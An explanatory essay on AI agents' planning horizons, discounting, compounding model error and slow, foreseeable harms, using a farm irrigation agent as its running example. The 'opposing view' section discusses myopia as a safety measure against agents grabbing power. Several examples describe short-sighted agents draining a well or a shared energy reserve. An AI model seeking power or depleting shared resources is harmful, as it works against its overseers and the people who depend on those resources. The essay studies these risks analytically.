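# Short planning horizons and the slow harms that can be foreseen

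## What is a planning horizon, and what is said to go wrong when it is short?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Many agents have a world model, a learned or built-in way of predicting what their actions will lead to. They use it to compare several possible courses of action and take the one with the best predicted result. The idea of choosing actions this way predates AI research. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes how the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that living things carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try out actions on them first.

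The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead for which an agent counts the consequences of its actions. A chess program that searches eight moves deep has a horizon of eight moves. After the opponent replies, it searches eight moves deep again from the new position. This makes it a rolling planner, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step, then plans again. The program must also judge the position where its search stops, for instance by counting pieces. The end value is the worth a planner assigns to that last state, and a planner without one treats everything beyond its horizon as worth nothing.

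Suppose an agent runs the irrigation pumps on a farm and decides once a day how much water to pump. The well can still yield 5,000 cubic metres. The agent pumps 80 a day and rain returns 30, so the well loses 50 a day and will run dry in 100 days. The farm will then lose a crop worth €50,000. Groundwater is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. The lost crop is a slow harm, meaning damage that builds up over many steps and falls mostly after a short horizon ends. How much the loss counts in today's pumping decision depends on how the designers set the horizon.

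### Discounting

Designers can set a horizon with a fixed window, as in chess, or with a discount factor, which is the usual method in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by rewarding them for good results. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward keeps 0.9 of its weight if it is one step away, 0.81 if it is two steps away, and 0.35 if it is ten steps away. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that an agent collecting one unit of reward at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 10. The general sum is 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the effective horizon and interpret as roughly the number of steps that carry significant weight.

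| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Weight left after 10 steps | Weight left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still carry weight. At γ = 0.9, 35% of the total weight lies beyond step ten. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the effective horizon to a half-life, the number of steps in which a reward loses half its weight, which is about six and a half at γ = 0.9. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps until no more than a chosen share of the total weight remains. For a share of 1%, that is 44 steps at γ = 0.9.

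The dry well is far beyond the horizon by either measure. With γ = 0.9, a €50,000 loss 100 days away counts as only about €1.33 today, so an agent that had to choose between €2 today and saving the whole crop would take the €2.

The discount factor applies per step, however long each step lasts. If the farmer has the pump agent decide every hour instead of every day and leaves γ at 0.9, its effective horizon shrinks from ten days to ten hours. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of a detonation engine, avoids this by fixing the time window first and then setting γ = 1 − (step length ÷ window length). Economists do something similar with a yearly discount rate. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of models that plan national energy systems over decades, calculates that a €1,000 cost in 2050 is equivalent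 to €671 in 2010 at a rate of 1%, €142 at 5% and €22 at 10%. The 10% rate corresponds to a γ of about 0.91 per year, or an effective horizon of 11 years.

A longer horizon does not always lead to a more prudent choice, because an agent can give weight to a later gain while giving too little to the loss that follows it. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can take a sure 10 now, or take nothing now, gain 50 at the next step and lose 50 at the step after. With a discount factor γ of 0.1, the agent gives the later sums little weight and takes the 10. At γ = 0.5, it values the gain at 25 and the loss at 12.5, so it chooses the second option. When γ is above roughly 0.72, it gives the loss enough weight to choose the sure 10 again.

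An agent can have a short planning horizon even when its designers care about the long term. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the evaluation horizon, which the problem's definition sets for measuring the agent's results, from the planning horizon, which designers can choose separately. The farmer cares about the whole season even if the pump agent plans for ten days. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats the gap between the two horizons as a source of misalignment in its own right, which can arise because the designers programmed the shorter horizon or because the agent lacks the computing power for a longer one.

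### Compounding error

Designers have good reason to distrust long predictions. A world model usually predicts one step, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors grow as the prediction gets longer. This is called compounding error. A walker who crosses a moor in fog by compass and pace count has the same problem. If the compass is three degrees off, after a kilometre the walker is about 50 metres to one side of the expected position, and every later leg of the route starts from the wrong place. A landmark corrects the walker's position, and fresh observations do the same for a rolling planner. But they correct only the planner's present position, and its forecast for step 100 still depends on a hundred predictions in a row.

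*World Reasoning Arena* (2026) measured the effect in eight world models and video generators, running the same sequences of nine actions from the same opening scenes in each. Consistency fell with every added action in every system. WAN 2.1 did worst, falling from about 90% to 30% over the nine rounds, and most systems were under 75% after the fifth or sixth. PAN declined slowly, which its developers attribute to training that enforces agreement between neighbouring frames.

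Planning can make matters worse because a planner picks the course with the best forecast, and the best of many forecasts is often wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

### The claim

A short horizon deals with compounding error by leaving out whatever lies past the reliable steps. The critics' complaint is that it leaves out too much. Their argument has three premises:

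1. Detailed predictions become worthless after a limited number of steps. No model will forecast which field of the farm needs water on the ninetieth day.
2. Some coarse quantities stay predictable for much longer. A coarse quantity is a total, an average or a threshold condition that leaves out the detailed state of the world, such as the amount of water left in the well.
3. A single short horizon discards both alike.

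If all three hold, an agent with one short horizon for everything will neglect some harms that it, or its designers, could have foreseen.

The familiar example supporting the second premise is climate, which can be forecast decades ahead although weather cannot. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes two situations in which slow, large-scale variables separate from fast detail. In one, a variable emerges from a great many small parts, as the pressure of a gas does from its particles or an economic indicator from millions of people. In the other, a few components change at different speeds, as share prices do when they jump about daily and drift over years. Forecasts of these slow variables are usually conditional on a given course of action continuing. For example, "The well runs dry in 100 days" is true if the pumping stays at 80 cubic metres a day.

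The third premise follows from arithmetic. The discount factor shrinks a reward according to its delay only, so a nearly certain loss shrinks by the same amount as one that is pure guesswork, if both have the same size and delay. A fixed window without an end value also treats the two losses the same way. Wang and colleagues call what lies past a short prediction the "unmodeled tail", and note that it still matters for any decision whose consequences fall there.

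Slow harms are also hard to deal with because no single step looks bad. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a driving system that merges a little assertively. Each merge avoids a collision, but one of them can set off a chain of braking further back. According to the paper, a longer prediction horizon alone probably would not solve the problem, because the system must also keep a record of what its earlier actions led to.

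### Three kinds of blindness

Critics often call a short-horizon agent blind to slow harms. "Blind" can mean that the agent cannot predict the harm, does not try to, or predicts it but gives it no weight, and each of these faults needs a different fix.

An agent cannot predict that the well will run dry if its world model has no variable for groundwater, or tracks groundwater so badly that its forecast for day 100 is noise. Such an agent needs a better model, because it would drain the well however long its planning horizon was.

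Another pump agent might have a good model that would predict a dry well if run forward 100 days, but its planner stops after ten. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) isolates this fault in agents built on large language models, which had to answer questions by following links through a network of facts. The study changed only the planning method and kept the language model, the agent's design and the scoring signal the same. Agents that took the best-looking link at each step lost accuracy quickly as the questions required more links. They fell into "myopic traps", links that score well in themselves but lead to a bad part of the network. Agents that simulated a few steps ahead before choosing avoided more of the early mistakes and could recover from the others.

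The third pump agent looks 100 days ahead and correctly predicts that the well will run dry, but it multiplies the loss by 0.00003 and keeps pumping. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a training method, describe the extreme case, γ = 0, where the effective horizon is a single step. Such an agent may "know" how to bring about a later result but will not act on it, because it does not "care" about the returns from later actions (the quotation marks are the paper's). Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, calculated how four electricity users would draw on a shared, self-renewing reserve if each maximised its own discounted service. The equations for the reserve were the same throughout, and no user lacked any information. When energy was scarce, users with γ = 0.95 sustained the reserve. Users with γ = 0.90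 ran it down, in the harsher of two scarcity settings to an average of 58% below the level at which it refills fastest.

A harm can also get no weight because the designers left it out of the objective. If the pump agent's reward covers only this year's crop, and the dry well ruins a neighbour's crop, raising γ, even to nearly 1, will not make the agent pump less. Wang and colleagues insist on separating such omissions from prediction errors, so that nobody blames an inaccurate model for a missing objective or assumes that a complete objective makes the predictions accurate.

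In practice the three faults overlap. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues describe short-sighted energy models as assuming that agents "do not know about or actively decide to ignore" expected developments, which covers both ignorance and indifference. The model produces the same investments either way, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to repair an agent. One setting can also cause two faults at once. Jiang and colleagues note that planners which search a tree of possible actions usually set their search depth using 1/(1−γ). Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 in such a planner gives distant harms less weight and also stops the search at step 10 instead of step 100.

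### The opposing view

Defenders of short horizons reply that distant forecasts mislead. The standard textbook reason for discounting is that uncertainty grows with delay. An agent that acts on a wrong forecast for day 100 gives up water today to prevent a harm that was never coming. Jiang and colleagues found that an agent whose model comes from limited data can do better with a shorter planning horizon than with the true one, even when it is judged over the true one. Coarse forecasts can also fail, because they hold only while other conditions stay the same, and the farmer may dig a second well. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* makes this point about public policy, where later policies and social change often intervene before a system reaches its long-run state.

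Safety researchers have another reason to favor short planning horizons, which would hold even if forecasts were perfect. An agent that ignores the far future has less reason to grab power, since power is mostly useful later. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses agents that give the future no weight and learn to imitate a person. Such an agent would never imitate badly now to make its task easier later. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a limited planning horizon among its possible safety measures, but acknowledges that a naive version might produce "AI agents that are incapable of long-term planning". Farquhar and colleagues developed their method for systems much more capable than present ones, whose plans people could no longer check, and do not recommend it for present systems.

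In this literature, "myopic" often means short-horizon, but *Non-myopia stories* uses it for a model that cares only about the current training episode, meaning one complete run of a training task. An episode can last hundreds of steps, so an agent that is myopic in this sense may still plan far ahead. Farquhar and colleagues also observe that an agent trained on immediate rewards can still behave in ways that work over long stretches, much as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph.

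Doubt about forecasts is a reason to ignore what the agent cannot predict, so this defence weakens wherever prediction improves. The worry about power is a reason to give the distant future no weight even when the agent can predict it well.

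## Why is a short horizon a sensible answer to an unreliable model?

One argument for short horizons is that planning further ahead with a poor model can lead to worse choices. Another is that long forecasts add little when plans are easy to change.

### How fast predictions go wrong

Suppose a world model's error in predicting a single step is at most ε, and each step multiplies earlier errors by a factor L. After H steps, the total error can reach ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as roughly ε × L^H ÷ (L − 1). If L is 1.1, one unit of error per step can grow to 16 units after 10 steps and almost 1,200 after 50. If L is 0.9, earlier errors shrink and the total never exceeds 10 units. The useful range of a forecast therefore depends on the system as well as the model.

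Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in *SmallWorlds*, which tested four kinds of world model on simulated physical tasks. MoSim, which learns equations of motion, had the lowest error on three of four physics tasks over 90 steps, but its error grew exponentially with the length of the prediction. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell at long range, probably because the object had stopped moving and so was easy to predict.

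Language models also become less accurate the further ahead they predict. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models predict a simulated company's cash, subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues, given the decisions its managers would take. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, scored 92.7 out of 100 one step ahead and 69.5 ten steps ahead. The predicted quantities are company totals, so being a total does not by itself make a quantity easy to forecast.

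The same study planted a false fact, a cash loss of $5,000 a week, in the models' picture of the company. A model that fed each prediction into the next lost 8 to 14 points at every prediction distance. One that worked out all the changes in a single pass lost 1.7 points on average. Better design can therefore remove part of the compounding error, but even without the false fact, the second model's score fell from 93.8 at one step to 81.7 at ten.

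Poor long predictions can also spoil an agent's behaviour. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside its own world model, to make a simulated figure walk. It earned a reward of about 955 when it practised on imagined sequences of 15 steps, and about 400 when the sequences were 64 steps long. They do not claim that the longer sequences caused the drop, since such training is sensitive to many settings.

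*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a study of robot control, found the opposite. Longer imagined practice produced better behaviour within the range tested. The study used a world model trained specifically to limit compounding error. A rival model, replaying the same actions, gave severely corrupted predictions by step 100 on all three tasks from one of the two benchmarks. The two studies are compatible if the right length depends on the quality of the model, and a 2015 theory explains why it should.

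### Why a longer horizon can make a plan worse

Jiang and colleagues studied an agent that builds its model by trying each action in each state and recording how often each result follows. It then plans as if those frequencies were exact. They assumed at first that the agent knows the rewards and has to estimate only the results of its actions.

A policy specifies an action for every state. At γ = 0 the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so (ignoring ties) only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. As γ rises, predictions start to matter, and more policies could be optimal under one model or another. Jiang and colleagues proved that this set of policies never shrinks as γ rises. Their proof changes the model so that the state sometimes stays the same for a step, which makes a long horizon cover no more events than a short one did. Any policy that could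 be optimal at the short horizon can then be optimal at the long one.

When γ is close enough to 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. For 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

Comparing a large set of policies is risky when data are scarce. If the agent has tried each action five times, some results will by luck have come up more often than they would in the long run. The more policies the planner compares, the more likely it is that one looks excellent only because of this luck, and the planner will choose that one. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it also happens when someone fits a very flexible curve to a few points and captures the noise. A short horizon reduces overfitting by limiting the choice of policies, just as a simpler curve does by limiting the fit.

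### The bound, term by term

Jiang and colleagues measured the damage as planning loss. This is the gap between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the policy the agent chose, measured in the real problem at the true discount factor, γ_eval, and from the state where the gap is widest. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(2 × S × A × Π / δ) / 2n )

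Here γ is the discount factor the planner uses, R_max is the largest reward available in one step, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ.

The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the true objective requires, which the agent would incur even with a perfect model. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it disappears when γ reaches γ_eval.

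The second term accounts for the loss from planning with an imperfect model. It falls as data accumulate, but halving it takes four times as many observations. It rises steeply with γ because more policies could be optimal and because the factor 2/(1 − γ)² grows.

With γ_eval = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1 per step, the two prices move as follows:

| Planner's γ | Effective horizon | First term (short-sightedness) | Factor that multiplies model error in the second term |
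|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 99 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 98 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 90 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 80 | 800 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0 | 20,000 |

The sum of the terms is usually smallest somewhere between the extremes, and the best point moves towards longer horizons as n grows.

The bound is a useful guide to this pattern but a poor estimate of the actual loss. The most an agent can earn in the example is 100, so a bound above 100 is uninformative. With 10 states, 2 actions, 95% confidence and all 1,024 policies counted, the agent would have to try each action in each state about 2,700 times just to bring the bound at γ = 0.9 down to 100.

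### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the pattern directly. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and set γ_eval at 0.99. For each problem they drew many small data sets, each with 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions. They planned with eleven values of γ, from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well each resulting policy did in the real problem.

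The loss was U-shaped in γ. Reward was lost at very short horizons because the planner ignored too much, and at very long ones because it overfit. Beyond some point, longer horizons produced policies that looked better in the estimated model but did worse in reality. The best γ averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 and rose as data accumulated. Those values give an effective horizon of two or three steps, in a problem whose true effective horizon was 100. A γ of 0.3 did badly with plenty of data and a γ of 0.99 did badly with little, so no fixed value was best at every data size. Choosing γ by testing it on held-out data did nearly as well as the best fixed value at each size.

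They found the same pattern in a game where the planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 100,000.

Later work supports the general idea. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a U-shaped curve for each of three restraints on a planner, namely a lower γ, more random actions and simpler policies. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that lowering γ helped more when data were scarcer. It also helped more in systems that move slowly between states, where a small sample covers less of what can happen. Systems with large stocks tend to be slow, so this finding counts against the critics of short horizons.

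However, random problems can show only so much. In the 1,000 problems, each action led to one of five states picked at random from ten, so the effects of a choice soon faded. None of the problems resembled a well whose water level drops a little each day, so an agent lost little by ignoring the distant future.

### Agents that cannot see everything

Real agents rarely observe the full state of the world. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that this strengthens the case for short horizons. They use the Blackwell discount factor, the value of γ beyond which a longer horizon no longer changes the best policy. Planning beyond it adds exposure to model error without improving the policy.

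They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states each, then merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups, so that the agent could tell which group it was in but not which state. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of groups fell. With a single group, the agent lost nothing by setting γ to 0.

They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five values of γ from 0 to 0.98. When the agents had exact readings, the longest horizon gave the highest reward. When the experimenters added moderate noise to the sensors, some shorter horizons did better than the longest. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

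The blurring experiment assumes that, within each group, the agent treats every hidden state as equally likely, whatever it has done before. This assumption matters for slow harms because it leaves the effect of the agent's actions on the hidden stock out of the calculation. A pump agent built this way, unable to see the water level, would rate a full well as likely after 90 days of heavy pumping as on the first day, so planning ahead could not help it. An agent that kept a record of how much it had pumped could take the depletion into account. The pole-balancing result does not rely on this assumption, but a pole falls within seconds and involves no slow harm.

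### How much a short horizon can lose

The first term of the bound does not shrink with better data. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it is 0.09 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 90, out of a possible 100. The theory used to justify short horizons therefore does not rule out losing almost all of the possible value.

How much a planner loses by using a short horizon depends on how much of the reward, or the harm, comes late. Suppose it must choose between 0.08 per step forever, and nothing for 25 steps followed by 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values the first option at 0.80 and the second at 0.72, so it takes the first. At the true discount factor of 0.99, the first is worth 8 and the second about 78. The planner gives up nine-tenths of what it could have had, even with a perfect model. If its choices had no effect on later rewards, it would lose nothing by using the shorter horizon.

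*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, relates this loss to measurable features of the problem. Lefebvre and Durand restate and tighten the result, which depends on how much an action can shift the odds of what happens next and how much the best and worst states differ in value. If an action can shift the odds by at most 10 percentage points and the best and worst states differ in value by 1, the limit on the loss in this example drops from 90 to about 8. If actions fully determine the next state and the values differ as much as they can, the limit returns to 90.

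Short horizons work well for some jobs. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a system that recommends products, when today's recommendation has no effect on tomorrow's. Pumping water is at the other extreme, because taking 80 cubic metres instead of 30 is certain to leave a different water level, and the next day starts from that level. For a stock like this, the theory gives no general guarantee that a short-horizon agent will avoid large losses.

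### One error level for everything

The bound also assumes that the agent has tried every action in every state equally often, so every part of its model is equally reliable. It sets one γ for the whole problem. It doesn't represent an agent that knows its water balance well but knows very little about next month's wheat price.

Planning with a uniform γ of 0.9 instead of 0.99 gives the same choices as planning with 0.99 in a world where every step has a 9% chance of being the last, with no further reward. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that shorter horizons and two other remedies for overfitting can all be written in a similar form, as blends of the estimated model with something else. The 9% chance is the same for the well and the wheat price.

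Using one horizon for the whole problem would be harmless if models were about equally good everywhere, but Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Safe World Models*, cite work that disputes that they are. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes allowing more elaborate plans in the parts of a problem where the model is more accurate. Lefebvre and Durand point out that a few states can make a long horizon necessary for the whole problem. A well about to run dry is a plausible example of such a state.

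The theory allows an agent to use what it knows well. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best planning horizon lengthened with more data and, for a fixed amount of data, when the planner put more weight on correct prior knowledge of how the world behaves. A farmer who knows that the well loses what the pump takes out and regains what the rain puts back has such knowledge. By the logic of Jiang and colleagues, this knowledge justifies a longer horizon for the well, which raises the question of whether an agent can use different horizons for different quantities.

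### Forecasts that improve as the day approaches

A second argument for looking only a short way ahead does not depend on overfitting. In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) observe that the distant future eventually becomes the near future. If a plan is easy to change, a decision-maker can wait until then for a better forecast.

Their model has a decision-maker who sets some level X in every period, such as a firm's output. The ideal level, θ, changes with conditions, and the cost of missing it is half the squared distance between X and θ. Changing X also has a cost, ½α × (change)², where α sets the size of this adjustment cost. Because the change is squared, one change of 2 units costs twice as much as two changes of 1 unit. The model therefore favours gradual preparation, and with it the use of long-range forecasts. In every period the decision-maker receives new forecasts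 for all later periods, and their accuracy depends on how far off each period is.

The best choice is a weighted average of the old level and the ideal levels expected in the present and future periods. Millner and Heyen regard α = 3 as a fairly large adjustment cost. At that value, with a discount factor of 0.95, the old level gets a weight of 58% and the present ideal level gets 19%. Each later period gets about 55% of the weight of the one before it, so the ideal level ten periods ahead gets roughly 0.05%.

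To compare forecasts at different distances, they imagined giving the decision-maker a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among them. Most of it went to forecasts one to four steps ahead, and very little went beyond ten steps, even when adjustment was very expensive. This held even when uncertainty rose steeply with distance. A simpler calculation had suggested that long-range forecasts were worth more in that case, but it ignored how later forecasts can replace earlier ones.

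This is good advice for many of a pump agent's decisions. If it waters a field because of a wrong rain forecast, it can water less the next day. But the result supports short forecasts more than it supports short horizons. Millner and Heyen's decision-maker cares about every future period, and at a discount factor of 0.95 its effective horizon is 20 steps. They also mention an earlier study of a renewable resource, where forecasts of outside shocks more than one step ahead had no value to the manager. Such a manager doesn't need long forecasts of shocks but can still value the stock that remains for later.

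Their model also assumes that conditions change for reasons outside the decision-maker's control. They say it suits a town adapting to climate change but not the world's effort to limit it, where the decisions alter the conditions. A pump agent emptying its own well also alters its conditions, so the model doesn't suit it either.

Finally, the decision-maker in the model can reverse any change at the same cost as making it. Some decisions cannot be changed once made. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a research summary, contrasts adjustable plans with a farmer's choice of crop, which the farmer makes once a season and cannot correct when the weather turns out differently.

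### When nobody can undo the choice

When a decision is permanent and better information will arrive later, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected gains leaves out. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value in the version from Arrow and Fisher (1974). Their paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied developments that permanently destroy a natural area whose future value is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, reached a related result, which he called the irreversibility effect.

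Suppose the farmer can drain a wetland and earn €10,000 a year from the new field. Nobody can restore the wetland afterwards. Next year a survey will show whether the wetland feeds the farm's well, and the odds are even. If it does, keeping it will be worth €36,000 that year, and if it doesn't, keeping it will be worth nothing. The farmer counts only this year and next, and does not discount next year's money.

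| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2, if the wetland feeds the well | Year 2, if it does not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| Never drain | €0 | €36,000 | €0 | €18,000 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | €0 | €36,000 | €10,000 | €23,000 |

A farmer who compares only draining now with never draining will drain, but waiting is better than both. Waiting is worth €5,000 more than a promise never to drain. This difference is the option value, and it exists because the farmer can still use the land if the survey finds that the wetland does not matter.

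Millner and Heyen's advice would be right if the farmer could restore the wetland for free. The farmer would drain it now, earn €10,000, read the survey and then choose the better use, for an expected total of €33,000. Draining it now is a mistake because the farmer can't undo it.

Option value does not justify refusing every irreversible step. If the field earned €15,000 in the first year, draining now would bring €25,000, more than waiting would. If no survey were coming, there would be nothing to wait for, and draining now would again be better. Arrow and Fisher conclude only that an efficient policy will generally involve "some restriction of the activity".

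A planner with a one-year horizon and no end value compares €10,000 with nothing and drains the wetland. To avoid this mistake, it needs to account for the fact that draining is permanent and that a survey is coming, and to give some weight to the year when the survey results arrive. It does not need a good forecast of the wetland's worth, which the farmer doesn't have either.

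## How can a total or an average be forecast when the details cannot?

Several mechanisms can keep a total, such as the water left in the well, predictable after the details no longer are, and each has its own limits.

### Why better measurements buy little time

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows until the forecast is no better than a guess. As Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, explain, the error after a time t is roughly the starting error × e^(λt). Here e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda), the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which errors grow. If Δ is the largest error a forecaster can accept, the forecast stays useful for

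time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ ÷ starting error).

The length of a useful forecast depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so each tenfold improvement in the instruments extends it by the same amount. If errors double every three days, instruments that are ten times better add about ten days, and instruments a hundred times better add only about twenty.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that errors in weather forecasts double every two to four days. He explained why even near-perfect instruments would not help much. Weather models leave out air movements that are too small for them to represent, and errors in those movements reach full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause larger-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. These errors then double every three days, so one degree becomes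 eight degrees in nine days. Lorenz concluded that nobody could forecast day-to-day weather more than a few weeks ahead. People often give the limit as two weeks, and *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, an encyclopedia entry, examines whether his work supports that figure.

The formula describes only average growth. Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, gives the example of an error that halves in nine steps out of ten and grows about 500,000-fold in the tenth. Over the long run it grows as fast as an error that doubles at every step, yet most one-step forecasts would be excellent. How far ahead a detailed forecast is useful therefore depends on the starting state, and a fixed planning window will be too long in some states and too short in others.

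### Starting states and outside conditions

Lorenz notes that forecast errors stop growing once they are as large as the error from picking a realistic state at random. By then the forecaster knows nothing about the particular state but still knows the range of realistic states and how common each one is. A forecaster may be able to predict how an outside change would alter that range.

Lorenz therefore separated two types of forecast, which he called predictions of the first and second kind. The first, an initial-condition forecast, starts from the present state and follows it forward in time. The second, a boundary-condition forecast, works out how the typical states would differ if something outside the system changed, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but does not predict the order in which the states occur. Lorenz meant both as climate forecasts, but later writers, including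 Palmer (1999) in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, also count ordinary weather forecasts as initial-condition forecasts.

In 1963 Lorenz published a small model that shows the difference. It has three variables, three equations and no randomness. Its path circles around one of two regions, called lobes, and crosses to the other at irregular times. Brayshaw (2018), in *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, supposed that an observer measures two of the variables with an error of 1 and cannot measure the third. Some paths that fit those measurements soon led to one lobe and some to the other. The error grew to about 30, in variables whose lowest and highest values are 40 to 50 apart.

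Brayshaw then added a constant outside forcing to the equations and ran the model again. The forcing visibly changed how often an observed variable took each of its values. A forecaster could predict this change without knowing the starting state.

According to Palmer, the model spends equal time in each lobe without forcing. With forcing, it spends more time in one than the other, but the centres of the lobes hardly move. This is like loading a die, which makes sixes more common but still leaves the next throw uncertain.

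Palmer also warns that if the real climate behaves in the same way, warming will partly take the form of familiar weather patterns becoming more or less frequent. Britain would have milder winters if the pattern that brings mild sea air became more common, and harsher ones if the pattern that blocks that air became more common. Nobody can work out such regional changes from the extra heat alone. Forecasters need a model that reproduces the patterns, and even then they can give only probabilities.

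### Averaging

Suppose the farm has 100 fields, and the forecast of each field's daily water need is typically too high or too low by 10 cubic metres. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel. The variance of an average of N independent values is the variance of one value divided by N, so the typical error of the average is 10 ÷ √100, or 1 cubic metre per field. The forecast for the whole farm is therefore off by about 100 cubic metres, instead of the 1,000 it would be if all the errors were in the same direction.

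Errors with a shared cause do not cancel in this way. A heatwave the forecast missed raises every field's water need at once. If the errors of any two fields have a correlation of 0.25, the average is off by about 5 cubic metres whether it covers 100 fields or 10,000.

Averages over time follow a similar rule, with an added term for how each value relates to later ones. *Spatial and Temporal Taylor's Law in 1-Dim Chaotic Maps* (Kojima, Mitsui and Ikegami, 2020) gives the formula. The average settles more slowly than it would with independent values if high values tend to follow high ones, as with warm months, and faster if low values tend to follow high ones.

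### Bookkeeping

Some quantities obey an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

stock tomorrow = stock today + inflow − outflow.

QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, a lecture in an online economics course, tracks a fish stock in the same way, adding growth and subtracting the catch. A model that includes this accounting identity can be wrong only about the starting stock and the flows.

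For a well, these errors add up but do not multiply. If the pump agent misjudges today's level by 100 cubic metres, its forecast for day 100 is also wrong by 100. If it misjudges each day's flows by 10 cubic metres at random, the errors partly cancel and come to about 100 after 100 days, which is two days' net loss. A constant bias does more harm. If the well loses 55 cubic metres a day instead of the forecast 50, it runs dry on day 91 instead of day 100. The forecast is still useful, and the agent itself decides the largest flow, which is the pumping.

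Bookkeeping works this well only when the flows do not depend strongly on the stock. The growth of a fish population depends on how many fish there are, so an error in the estimated stock changes the predicted growth, which changes the error in the next year's estimate. The accounting identity still holds, but it no longer keeps errors small.

### Inertia

Large stocks change slowly. The well holds 5,000 cubic metres, so a day's pumping removes less than 2% of it, and one unexpectedly wet day hardly changes the date it runs dry. Lorenz points out that if sea-surface temperature varies slowly enough, a forecaster can predict it for some time by assuming it stays the same. For a similar reason, a forecast that no new ice age will begin in the next century is almost certain to be right.

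Brayshaw explains how forecasters combine the slowly changing ocean with the fast-changing weather. A forecast of tomorrow's weather can treat the ocean's temperature as fixed. A forecast for next season has to start from the ocean's present state and follow its changes, because the ocean affects the weather. It treats the daily weather as a range of possibilities that depends on the ocean. The seasonal forecast is therefore an initial-condition forecast for the ocean and a boundary-condition forecast for the weather.

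Inertia lets forecasters predict averages further ahead, but not indefinitely. According to Lorenz, averaging cannot turn an irregular series into a regular one, so climate also becomes unpredictable far enough ahead. The limit may differ for each average. Lorenz imagined a case in which yearly averages are predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages are predictable twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

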